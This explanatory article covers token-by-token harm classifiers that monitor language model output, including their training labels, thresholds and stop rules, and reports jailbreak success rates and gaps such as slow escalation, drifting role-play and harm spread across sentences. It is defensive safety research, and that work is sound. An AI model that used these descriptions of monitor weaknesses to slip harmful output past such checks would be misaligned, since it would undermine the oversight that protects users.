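# Token-by-token harm monitoring of language model output: what per-token classifiers can and cannot detect

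## Scoring a response while it is being written

Token-by-token harm monitoring is a safeguard for chatbots and other products that run on language models. A program called a streaming classifier runs alongside the language model that is answering the user (the guarded model). After every token (a word or part of one), the classifier gives the unfinished answer a new harm score, and the application cuts the answer off if the score gets too high.

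One well-documented system of this kind guards the Claude models of the AI company Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained its classifiers on examples that a language model had generated from a constitution, here a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Anthropic has not released those classifiers, but anyone can download the streaming classifiers described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and the one that Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) built at Astroware AI and describe in *HaloGuard 2.0*.

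### One token at a time

A language model has no finished answer in store when the first word appears on the screen. It takes the request and whatever text it has produced so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. That token joins the text, and the computation runs again. *SentGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard that works sentence by sentence, writes the step in the usual notation:

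yₜ ~ p( · | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

Here x is the request, y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens already written, and yₜ is the next one. The part of a response written so far is called a prefix. When the guarded model has produced 200 tokens, a classifier that scores the response at that point has to work with a 200-token prefix of an unfinished text.

Most chat products stream their answers, meaning they show the tokens as they arrive, because a long answer can take many seconds and people mind the wait less if they can start reading. pranav_pratik (2025) makes this point to developers on a Microsoft forum in *Real‑Time AI Streaming with Azure OpenAI and SignalR*.

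Older guards classify a response only once it is complete. If the response is streamed, the user may already have read a harmful passage by the time the guard flags it, as Lenin and colleagues point out. The product could hold back the whole answer until the check is done, but then it loses the speed advantage of streaming. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a compromise. By default, Amazon's Bedrock service holds back one or more chunks of text, checks them and then releases them, which adds some delay. Microsoft describes another compromise for its Azure OpenAI service, an asynchronous filter that releases text immediately and checks it in parallel, so a user can see a passage before the filter has acted on it.

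A streaming classifier narrows this gap but does not fully close it. Unless the product keeps a short buffer, the user has already received whatever the guarded model wrote between the onset (the first point at which the response contains unsafe content) and the stop. Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They took 10,000 complete outputs from attempts to get past the safeguards, of which their system blocked 96.7%. Where the output classifier had blocked the response, they cut the text at the first token whose score crossed the limit and asked a language model whether the remaining text was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. This figure is low, but it depends on one model's judgement of what counts as harmful. The surrounding software can also fail. During a public test of an earlier version, one attacker appeared to have beaten the system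 completely, until the researchers found a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the response.

### What "per-token" refers to

A per-token classifier gives a score at each token, but in the systems discussed here that score depends on the whole response so far, not only the latest token. The score at token 200, for example, depends on tokens 1 to 200 and, in many designs, on the user's request as well.

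A list of single words, by contrast, treats token 200 the same way whatever came before it. Microsoft, for example, lets customers add a blocklist of specific terms or patterns to the filters on Azure OpenAI. If "poison" is on the list, the filter fires on a detective story and on a toxicology lecture. A list of single words also misses a dangerous passage made up of ordinary words. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a reply that opens "Sure, here is the recipe", which is harmless or not depending entirely on what the user asked for.

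Language models, and the classifiers that developers make out of them, are causal networks, which means that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position, the network computes a hidden state, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in HaloGuard 2.0), from the current token and the information retained from earlier tokens. A small final layer then turns the hidden state into a score. The hidden state at position 200 depends only on the first 200 tokens, so it would be the same whether the response stopped there or continued for pages. A single pass over a response therefore yields a valid score for every prefix of it.

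This also keeps the amount of computation manageable. Without it, a developer would have to rerun a full-response guard repeatedly on the growing text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulated this by resubmitting everything written so far after each block of 32 tokens. For an answer of 640 tokens, this means 20 passes over a total of 6,720 tokens, while the streaming version processes 640. In the experiment, the streaming version's running time grew nearly in proportion to the length of the answer, and the repeated full check became increasingly slow by comparison. Lenin and colleagues measured a monitoring time of 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when one data-centre chip monitored 64 responses at once. Some designs don't need a separate pass at all. *PGuard* (2026) assesses the text so far using the hidden state that the guarded model already computes to predict its next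 token.

The architecture allows a classifier to use the prefix, but the classifier has to learn to use it well during training. Lenin and colleagues found that their own network sometimes flagged "crack" when it meant a pastry, and "kill the lights", much as a word list would.

A harder problem, which better training cannot remove, is that many prefixes could lead to either a harmful or a harmless response. A sentence that begins by listing what one would need to make a certain compound may continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. The right score at such a point depends on what the classifier's developers trained it to predict. Some classifiers score the harm already present in the text, while others, such as the one in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), score the harm likely to follow.

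### Scores, thresholds and errors

The final layer produces a raw number called a logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. To turn the logit z into something that behaves like a probability, Sharma and colleagues pass it through the sigmoid function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95, and a logit of −3 becomes about 0.05. The developer then picks a threshold. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) uses the simplest stop rule, under which generation can stop as soon as any token's score reaches the threshold. Other rules require more than one high score.

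A false positive is a harmless response that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high.

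Lenin and colleagues ran their English classifier on 12,347 responses from six public test sets, of which a little under half were harmful. It flagged 14.3% of the harmless responses and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones. The middle column of the table scales these results down to 1,000 responses. The right-hand column applies the same two error rates to 1,000 responses of which only 10 are harmful, an invented figure that is nearer to what an ordinary product might face.

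| | Mix as in the test sets | Harm is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 485 | 10 |
| of these, flagged | 390 | 8 |
| of these, missed (false negatives) | 95 | 2 |
| Harmless responses | 515 | 990 |
| of these, flagged (false positives) | 74 | 142 |
| of these, passed | 441 | 848 |
| Recall | 390 / 485 = 80% | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Precision | 390 / 464 = 84% | 8 / 150 = 5% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

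The classifier is the same in both columns. The lower rate of harmful responses is enough on its own to make 19 out of 20 flags false alarms. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier would behave in a live product.

For this reason, developers who deploy these systems pay close attention to how often they interrupt ordinary traffic. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues opened to public attack refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any product. Their next version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. The successor described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% more compute.

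Classifiers are somewhat less accurate when they score an unfinished response. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares streaming classifiers with counterparts that receive the complete response, and reports an average loss of about two points. On English responses, the largest streaming classifier had an F1 score of 81.1 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for its counterpart. I would not read too much into how small this gap is, because F1 does not measure how early a classifier flags harm.

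 A classifier that stops a response one line too late gets full credit for catching it.

### Among the other safeguards

A streaming classifier is usually one of several safeguards. The first is the guarded model's own training to refuse dangerous requests, which is easy to get around. Sharma and colleagues tested a Claude model against a large set of jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that circumvent a model's safeguards. Without classifiers, the model withstood only 14% of the attempts. The figure rose to over 95% when classifiers checked both the request and the response.

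The next layer checks the request before the guarded model starts to answer. Qwen3Guard's streaming version scores the user's message, and the application decides whether to go on before the scoring of each output token begins. The last measures operate after the fact and across conversations. According to Microsoft's *content filter* documentation, Azure OpenAI not only filters but also monitors for content and behaviour that suggest a customer is breaking the terms of use. Sharma and colleagues expect that developers will need to watch for new jailbreaks and patch them quickly. They borrow the "swiss-cheese" picture from accident research, in which every slice has holes and safety depends on the holes not lining up.

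On a random sample of prompts from their public test, Sharma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Checking the request brought this down to 2%, and adding the output classifier brought it to 0.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the request check, at least on these prompts. (The starting figure is probably low because many attackers had watered down their questions to slip past the classifiers.) The reason to check the output as well is that harm can't always be predicted from the request. As examples, Lenin and colleagues list conversations that escalate slowly, role-play that drifts, and instructions hidden in a web page or document given to the model.

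### Why chemical and biological weapons come first

The downloadable classifiers cover a broad range of harms; HaloGuard 2.0's constitution has 46 policies. Anthropic aims its classifiers more narrowly, at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising chemicals listed in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

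Sharma and colleagues base this choice on the fear that a language model could give a non-expert something like expert ability. They argue that, to provide serious help of this sort, the model's answers must be detailed and specific, and they must be reliable because a non-expert cannot check them. The model must also help with the great majority of the questions that come up, because a weapons programme involves many steps and a failure at one can make the whole programme fail. They therefore worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a domain.

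They make a rough estimate with a toy model. Suppose a process has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and a person with an unguarded model gets each one right 95% of the time. With the classifiers in place, suppose the person gets a full answer at 60% of the steps and a half-detailed one at the other 40%, where the chance of success drops to 50%. The average chance of success per step is then 77%. The loss compounds over 50 steps, and in the researchers' simulation the overall chance of success falls by a factor of about 100,000. They offer this only as an illustration. Real steps depend on one another, and someone who gets a poor answer can often notice that something went wrong and ask again.

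## What the score at each token predicts

At least four quantities are called per-token harm scores, and the same half-written answer can score high on one and low on another.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a reply that shows how much these quantities can differ. A user asked for four things at once: some numbers in order, a poem about the ocean, instructions for breaking into someone's email, and a healthy breakfast. The language model supplied all four, in that order. The table shows the label a token from each of three parts of the reply would get under each quantity.

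| What the score stands for | Poem | Email break-in | Breakfast recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final label: the finished response will be harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Onset label: the text so far is already unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Future risk: the average harm of likely continuations | depends on how many continuations include the break-in | high | high |
| Word label: this word contributes to the harm | harmless | harmful for nouns, verbs and adjectives | harmless |

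The recipe is harmless on its own, but its tokens still count as unsafe under the onset label because every prefix that reaches the recipe contains the break-in instructions.

### Copying the final label to every token

Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier, whose final layer they call a value head, on the final label. Each training response has a single label y, which is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, compares that label with the score at every prefix:

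L = λ · L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here pₜ is the score after t tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln pₜ for a harmful response and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. A score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 in either case, while a score of 0.99 on a harmless response gives a loss of 4.6. L_next is the standard language-model loss for predicting the next token. Sharma and colleagues kept it, with weight λ, as a regularizer, an extra term that discourages the network from fitting the harm labels too closely.

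This method is attractive because nobody has to find where the harm starts. Each answer generated from the constitution is already labeled. *Predict, Don't React* objects that the method marks words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever an unsafe response contains them. That is true of each individual label, but the network is trained on many harmful and harmless responses that start with "The", so it learns an intermediate score for the word, and the value of that score is a problem.

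### One opening, two endings

Suppose that 100 training responses share the same harmless opening and that 50 of them later turn harmful. The classifier has only the opening to go on, so it must give all 100 the same score p. The total cross-entropy at that point is

L(p) = −50 ln p − 50 ln(1 − p)

The slope is zero where 50/p = 50/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.5. This score correctly predicts the share of these responses that turned harmful, but it is wrong as a rating of the opening itself, which contains nothing harmful. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a core challenge of streaming classification. A score of 0.05 would suit the opening better, but it would raise the average loss from 0.69 to 1.52.

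If only 5 of the 100 turn harmful, the same calculation gives p = 0.05. The score for the same opening is ten times lower because the developers collected fewer harmful endings. Developers largely choose this proportion themselves. Lenin and colleagues' two training sets for HaloGuard 2.0, for example, had 30.2% and 50.2% unsafe responses, far more than an ordinary product would see. So a score of 0.5 from a classifier trained on final labels doesn't mean that half of such answers will be harmful in live use.

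Long openings seldom repeat exactly, but the arithmetic is the same for any group of prefixes that the network cannot tell apart.

Sharma and colleagues made a change during training that reduces the problem, although they give a different reason for it. In place of the score at each token, they gradually substituted the highest score so far:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₜ) + ω · (highest σ(z) up to token t)

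The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. The running maximum matches how the classifier works in use, because the application can't take back a decision to stop. But with the running maximum, only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal, which can make training unstable. Training starts with the direct score because it gives every token its own signal.

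Training with a running maximum can greatly lower the score on an opening shared by harmful and harmless responses. Suppose the opening takes up the first 20 tokens of 200-token responses, half of which turn harmful, and the classifier scores everything after the opening perfectly. In a harmful response, the loss penalises a low score on the opening for only 20 tokens. In a harmless response, it penalises a high score for all 200, because the running maximum never falls. The loss is therefore lowest when the opening scores 20 / (20 + 200), or about 0.09, instead of 0.5. This example is simplified, but it fits the reported finding that the running maximum improved performance. The resulting score is also no longer a plain probability that the response will turn out harmful.

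### Giving confident tokens more weight

Cunningham and colleagues kept the final label and changed how much each token counts. Their classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations, and each training exchange still has one label. With zₜ for the logit at token t (which they first average over a window of 16 tokens), the loss is

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(zₜ)), where wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

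The weights are a softmax of the logits, so they add up to 1 and the highest logits get most of the weight. The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. As τ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the highest logit, and with a very large τ every token counts equally. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1. The table gives a worked example for an exchange with three scored tokens.

| | Logit | Score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
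|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Token 2 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Token 3 | +3 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Plain average | | | | 2.69 | 1.03 |
| Softmax-weighted | | | | 0.06 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the low scores on the first two tokens now add almost nothing to the loss, so the classifier can score a harmless opening as harmless as long as it gives a high score later. If the exchange is harmless, the one false alarm gets nearly all the weight, and the loss is three times the plain average. This asymmetry suits a streaming classifier because a single flag blocks everything that follows. The weighting also made attacks less successful in tests.

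The weights are relative, however, so if all three logits were −4 in a harmful exchange, each token would have a weight of one third and the loss would be 4.02. Training would then raise at least one score, but not necessarily the score where the harm appears. The loss allows a classifier to keep its scores low until that point, but does not require it to. The score could also peak on the first token of the answer if the request is enough to predict the label.

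### Marking where the harm begins

Onset labels mark where the harm in a response begins. Every token before the onset is labelled safe (0), and every token from the onset to the end of the response is labelled unsafe (1). If 100 responses share the same harmless opening, the best score on that opening is 0 whether 50 of them later turn harmful or 5. Labelling becomes the difficult part, because someone has to find the onset in a very large number of responses.

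The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen team automated the search. For each prefix of an unsafe response, several language models write continuations (rollouts), and the team's full-response guard classifies each completed text. If it classifies at least 85% of them as unsafe or controversial, the prefix becomes a candidate. The team chose the 85% threshold because its results matched human annotations well in pilot experiments.

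Rollouts alone exaggerate the risk, because language models sometimes write harmful continuations whatever the last token was. The team therefore added a second check, in which a large language model reads only the prefix and judges whether it is already unsafe, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The onset is the first token at which both checks flag the text as unsafe, and all later tokens get the label of the whole response. The loss is the average cross-entropy over all response tokens for the severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe), plus a similar term for the category of harm for tokens labelled controversial or unsafe.

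Lenin and colleagues obtained their onsets in two other ways. For the first phase of training, a language model quoted the earliest passage that made the response unsafe, and software located the quotation in the text. For the second phase, they generated the harmless lead-in and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew the exact boundary. To teach the classifier when to fire as well as whether to, they weighted tokens within 16 positions of the onset 5 times as heavily as other tokens in the first phase and 3 times as heavily in the second. In a 200-token response with its onset in the middle, 33 tokens fall within this window, and with a weight of 5 they account for about half of the loss.

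Onset labels add no information when a response is harmful from its first token. In the first training phase, only 3,122 of the 144,721 unsafe responses (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm. In the rest, every token was labeled unsafe, which is the same as copying the final label to every token. The resulting classifier's scores depended mostly on the request, not the response. To correct this, Lenin and colleagues built a second training set in which 51.2% of unsafe responses begin with safe text. Their multilingual model had no onset labels outside English, so for other languages it was in effect a final-label classifier.

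Someone who has the whole response may also mark the onset too early, at the start of a sentence whose first few words are neutral. *Predict, Don't React* reports this problem in the Qwen team's test set, where the flagged sentence typically begins with neutral wording. If training labels have the same flaw, the shared-opening problem recurs on a few tokens, and HaloGuard 2.0 gives those tokens extra weight. The Qwen team's second check guards against this because the judge has only the prefix.

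Lenin and colleagues also excluded responses from the loss when two judges disagreed about them. This keeps the labels clean but removes cases near the line between analysis and a usable procedure. They concede that this line is sometimes "genuinely contested".

### Sampling what might come next

StreamGuard, the classifier in *Predict, Don't React*, predicts future risk. A team at SB Intuitions defines the target for a prefix as the expected harm of the completed response:

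V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = E[ O(x, y₁ … yₜ + continuation) ]

Here x is the request, O is a judge that gives a completed response a harm score from 0 to 1, and the expectation is over plausible continuations. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the team estimates it by sampling. Four language models (two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) write four continuations each, the full-response version of Qwen3Guard scores all 16, and their average score is the label. If 12 of the 16 score 1 and the rest score 0, the label is 0.75. Cross-entropy with that label is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.75, so the classifier learns to output the average. The last token of the response gets the actual label of 0 or 1.

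The final label is a cruder version of StreamGuard's label because it records how only one continuation turned out. A network trained on final labels has to average over many training responses to arrive at a probability, whereas StreamGuard does the averaging before training. StreamGuard differs more sharply from the Qwen team's method, although both sample continuations. The Qwen team treats a high score on a prefix that contains nothing unsafe yet as an error to correct, while StreamGuard is meant to produce such scores.

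In the team's comparison, the largest StreamGuard model did somewhat better than the largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard. Its average F1 on six sets of responses was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard. Of 813 unsafe responses, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence and missed 4.9% altogether, while Qwen3Guard flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. Their false positive rates on harmless responses that resemble answers to unsafe requests were nearly the same, at 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard.

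These results are weak evidence that StreamGuard can forecast harm. In 91% of the 813 responses, the first harmful sentence is also the first sentence of the response, which leaves little text in which to give a warning. All 813 are unsafe, so a classifier that fired at every suspicious request would also do well. The false positive test makes indiscriminate firing unlikely, but it doesn't measure whether the score rises before the harm appears in a response that starts harmlessly.

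The SB Intuitions team also varied how it made the labels, and the results show how much "expected harm" depends on who writes the continuations:

| How the team made the labels | Fired in time | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, average score | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B only, average score | 93.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B only, average score | 85.9% | 4.4% |
| Four models, highest score | 95.1% | 6.8% |
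| Four models, lowest score | 82.5% | 4.1% |

A model that often refuses will write harmless continuations, which lower the label, while a compliant model will raise it. The score is therefore meaningful only for a particular set of models and a particular judge. Because the labels attach to stretches of text rather than to one model's tokens, the team could also train classifiers from other model families on them, and one small Gemma model missed only 3.5% of the 813 responses. Labelling roughly every eighth token worked about as well as labelling far more of them.

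### Labelling individual words

Li and colleagues wanted labels finer than one for a whole response or one for the point where harm begins, so they built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 pairs of requests and responses with a label on every word. They first tried two ways of finding the harmful words. One picked out words to which a safety-trained model and an uncensored model gave very different probabilities, and the other had a language model delete words until the text was harmless. They checked the results by hand, were satisfied with neither method, and chose a simpler rule. A language model labels each sentence, and within a harmful sentence all nouns, verbs and adjectives count as harmful, while words such as "the", "with" and "and" do not. Under this rule, 32.8% of the words in the main group of harmful responses are labeled harmful.

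The rule is crude because it marks an ordinary verb in a harmful sentence the same way as the name of a weapon. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture all the nuances of harmful content.

They trained a classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, on a loss with three parts:

L = α · L_word + (1 − α) · L_response + β · L_logic

L_word is the cross-entropy on the word labels. L_response is the cross-entropy for a separate prediction, made at the last token, of whether the whole response is harmful. L_logic ties the two together through the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful word. If r is the predicted probability that the response is harmful and m is the highest word score, then

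L_logic = −ln(1 − r + r · m)

When r = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the two predictions differ widely and the term is 1.27. If m rises to 0.9 and r stays the same, the term drops to 0.09.

The largest version of the monitor reached an average F1 of 97.5 across harmful and harmless responses. A model of the same size that Li and colleagues trained on complete responses scored 78.6 when applied to unfinished ones, mainly because it flagged 37% of the harmless responses. On average, the monitor flagged a harmful response after the first 18% of it. These figures come from FineHarm's own test split and measure verdicts on responses, so they do not show that the word scores pick out the right words.

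The score at each word seems to be partly a forecast. Li and colleagues use it at run time to estimate whether the whole response, including the part still to come, will be harmful. They also report that the monitor's score rises at "However" in a response that first condemns a crime and then offers a guide to it. The labelling rule never marks a conjunction as harmful, so the raised score must come from what usually follows the word.

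How Li and colleagues filtered the data matters more for dangerous chemistry. They kept a harmful response only if it contained at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response only if every sentence in it was harmless. They started with 14,064 harmful and 29,564 harmless responses and finished with 12,837 and 16,245. If the filter explains the whole difference, it removed about 1,200 responses that were harmful overall although no single sentence was. It also removed 45% of the harmless responses, because some sentence in them looked harmful or sensitive. FineHarm therefore gives a classifier no examples of harm that exists only in the combination of sentences, and few examples of harmless answers on alarming subjects.

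### One opening under all four targets

An answer that begins "Making this compound begins with" could still become a refusal, an overview or a procedure. Suppose that 30 of 100 such openings in the training data led to a procedure, and that sampled continuations do so at the same rate.

| Target | Label if it becomes a refusal or an overview | Label if it becomes a procedure | Best score on the opening |
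|---|---|---|---|
| Final label, every token equal | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Final label, softmax-weighted | 0 | 1 | near 0, if a later token scores high |
| Onset label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Word label | 0 | 1 for "making", "compound" and "begins", 0 for "this" and "with" | 0.30 or 0, depending on the word |

The last row shows that the shared-opening problem also affects word labels. The labelling model read the whole sentence before labelling its words, but the classifier has to score "compound" before the rest of the sentence is generated. The onset row assumes that the labeller puts the onset after these five words. If the labeller marked the whole sentence instead, the score would go back up to 0.30.

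The numbers also change if the classifier reads the user's request. If the user has plainly asked for a weapon and 14 of 16 sampled continuations comply, the future-risk label for the same five words is about 0.88. That exceeds the Qwen team's 85% limit, but their prefix-only judge would not flag the five words as unsafe, and the onset label would stay at 0.

"Steering toward danger" best describes a future-risk score, which predicts where the text is likely to go. A plain final-label score is also a forecast, and it depends on the proportion of harmful endings in the training data. An onset score detects that the response has already become dangerous, so it can't give a warning beforehand. An application that acts on early warnings will sometimes cut off an answer that was about to become a refusal or a textbook overview.

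The continuations used to estimate future risk come from models other than the guarded one, and under a jailbreak the guarded model may produce text that those models rarely would. The judge's mistakes also carry over into the labels, so a kind of harm that the judge overlooks in finished responses does not raise the label of any prefix.

The targets also differ in how they can represent an answer that is harmful as a whole but not in any particular part. A final label or a future-risk label can mark such an answer as harmful, because both are based on a judgement of a complete response. An onset label requires a first unsafe point, and any choice of one here would be partly arbitrary. Word labels require at least one harmful sentence, and FineHarm retains none of these answers.

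## How scores become a decision to stop

A classifier that scores every token produces several hundred scores for an ordinary answer. The application uses a stop rule to turn them into one decision about whether to let the answer continue or cut it off. The rule determines how much evidence the application needs before it stops the answer.

### A single threshold

The simplest rule, which Sharma and colleagues use, stops the output at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold τ. This is the same as comparing τ with the highest score so far, so one score above τ stops a response of 2,000 tokens even if the other 1,999 score close to zero.

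The application can't undo a stop. A guard that reads complete responses can weigh an alarming opening against the refusal that follows it. But if the application stops at the opening, the user never sees the refusal, and the classifier never gets the text that would have changed its score. Letting the answer continue is less final, because the classifier scores the text again after the next token. HaloGuard 2.0 has the same asymmetry. Lenin and colleagues latch its verdict, so once a response counts as unsafe, it stays unsafe regardless of later scores.

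An application can still make the first alarm less disruptive. Lenin and colleagues suggest replacing the rest of the answer with a safe completion, or letting the answer finish and sending it for review. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe starts with a classifier that uses little compute. If that classifier gives a high score, the system only passes the exchange to a more accurate classifier, whose score then counts towards the final decision. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the first classifier passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

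Developers find the threshold by searching. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their request and output classifiers, and kept the pair that blocked the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, they allowed a false positive rate of 5% on single questions and an increase of 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

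### How false alarms add up

A long answer gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. As an illustration, suppose that each token of a harmless response has the same small chance q of a false alarm, independently of the others, and that one alarm stops the response. All n tokens must pass for the response to survive, which happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of a wrongful stop is therefore

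1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| False alarms per token | Response of 1,000 tokens | Response of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |

Under these assumptions, a classifier that is right about 99.99% of harmless tokens would still wrongly stop most very long harmless answers. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of Claude.ai traffic, responses averaged about 607 tokens. To stop only 0.1% of harmless responses of that length, a classifier could raise at most about 1.6 false alarms per million tokens.

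It is unrealistic, however, to assume that false alarms are independent. The texts scored at tokens 200 and 201 differ by a single token, so a false alarm at one will often continue at the next. If false alarms came in runs of 50 tokens, an average of one false alarm per million tokens would mean one run per 50 million tokens, and the chance of stopping a 1,000-token response would fall from 0.1% to about 0.002%. False alarms also cluster by subject. A long answer about gardening may have almost no risk of a false alarm while a short one about chemical attacks in the First World War has a high risk, so a single value of q can't describe both. Even without independence, an extra token can raise the chance of a stop under a single threshold but never lower it.

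Li and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in the models they built for comparison. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained on complete responses, wrongly flagged 1.9% of harmless responses when it gave one verdict at the end and 20.8% when it gave a verdict at every token. Repeated judgement explains only part of this increase, because the model had never trained on unfinished text.

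### Requiring more than one high score

The Streaming Content Monitor, Li and colleagues' own classifier, marks a token as harmful if its score reaches a threshold θ. The application stops the output once the response contains k marked tokens, which don't have to be next to each other. Li and colleagues call this delay-k detection, and with k = 1 it is the same as the single-threshold rule.

As k rose from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues leave the choice of k to the operator, but recommend a small k for filtering children's content and a larger one for customer service, where wrongly cutting off a customer matters more.

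The count never resets, so scattered false alarms can still add up over a long response. In the illustration with one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, setting k = 3 stops about 0.015% of harmless 1,000-token responses, compared with 9.5% at k = 1. It still stops 8% of harmless 10,000-token responses.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags a response at a token only if the classifier has labelled both that token and the one before it unsafe or controversial. The Qwen team calls this debouncing, a term from electronics for ignoring a switch's brief flicker. A single safe token resets the rule, so isolated alarms don't accumulate, but requiring a second alarm delays detection by one token. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would become 1 in 100 million at each position. Neighbouring scores tend to be correlated, so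 the real gain must be much smaller.

A classifier's training labels partly determine which of these rules suits it. The Streaming Content Monitor was trained on word labels that mark "the" and "with" as harmless even in a harmful sentence, so its high scores are likely to have gaps between them. A rule that requires two high scores in a row could miss many of them, but a rule that counts high scores is unaffected by the gaps. Qwen3Guard's labels mark every token as harmful from the point where the harm begins, so its high scores should come in unbroken runs.

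HaloGuard 2.0 has a two-part rule. The application stops the output if one score reaches 0.975, or if two scores in a row reach 0.70:

pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70

Lenin and colleagues took the two-in-a-row test from Qwen3Guard to catch answers that drift into harm, where the evidence is moderate but sustained. They added the single-token test, with its higher threshold, for very short answers. For the English classifier, they rejected any rule that could not fire on a harmful response of one to three tokens. Their multilingual classifier doesn't meet that standard, because it needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.675 and so cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens.

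The next table applies the rules to three invented series of scores. The thresholds in the first three rows are also invented, to make the rules comparable.

| Stop rule | 0.1, 0.1, 0.98, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.75, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score of at least 0.90 | stops at token 3 | never stops | never stops |
| Three scores of at least 0.70, anywhere | never stops | stops at token 5 | stops at token 6 |
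| Two scores in a row of at least 0.70 | never stops | stops at token 4 | never stops |
| HaloGuard 2.0's rule | stops at token 3 | stops at token 4 | never stops |

A developer can't tell from the scores alone which answer is right. The lone 0.98 could be a mistake on a harmless word, or it could be the score of the only harmful word in a very short reply.

### Averaging the scores

Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores before comparing them with a threshold. While training their linear probe, they replace the logit at each token with the mean of the latest 16:

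z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Without averaging, a single token with an unusually high score could get a whole exchange flagged. Harmful content should produce consistently high scores, so its average should stay high.

Once the probe is in use, they switch to an exponential moving average:

mₜ = α · zₜ + (1 − α) · mₜ₋₁

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old logits lose influence. The reason for the switch is that a sliding mean has to store the last 16 values for every response in progress, while the moving average stores one number.

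Two worked examples show what the sliding mean gains and what it costs. Both are illustrations, with a threshold of 0 on the averaged logit. In the first, fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of +8, which on its own corresponds to a score of 0.9997. The mean is

(15 × (−4) + 8) / 16 = −3.25

so the application doesn't stop. The lone logit would have to exceed +60 to bring the mean above 0.

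In the second example, the logits change from −4 to +2 when the harmful passage begins, and stay there. After j harmful tokens the mean is

(−4 × (16 − j) + 2 × j) / 16 = (6j − 64) / 16

The average over the 16-token window is −0.25 after ten harmful tokens and +0.125 after eleven, so the application stops at the 11th. A single threshold on the raw logits would have stopped at the first. Stronger evidence shortens the delay, so if the logits jumped to +8, the application would stop at the 6th token. A long harmless introduction doesn't lengthen the delay, because the window only covers 16 tokens. With an average over the whole response, the delay would be much longer, because every harmless paragraph would lower the average.

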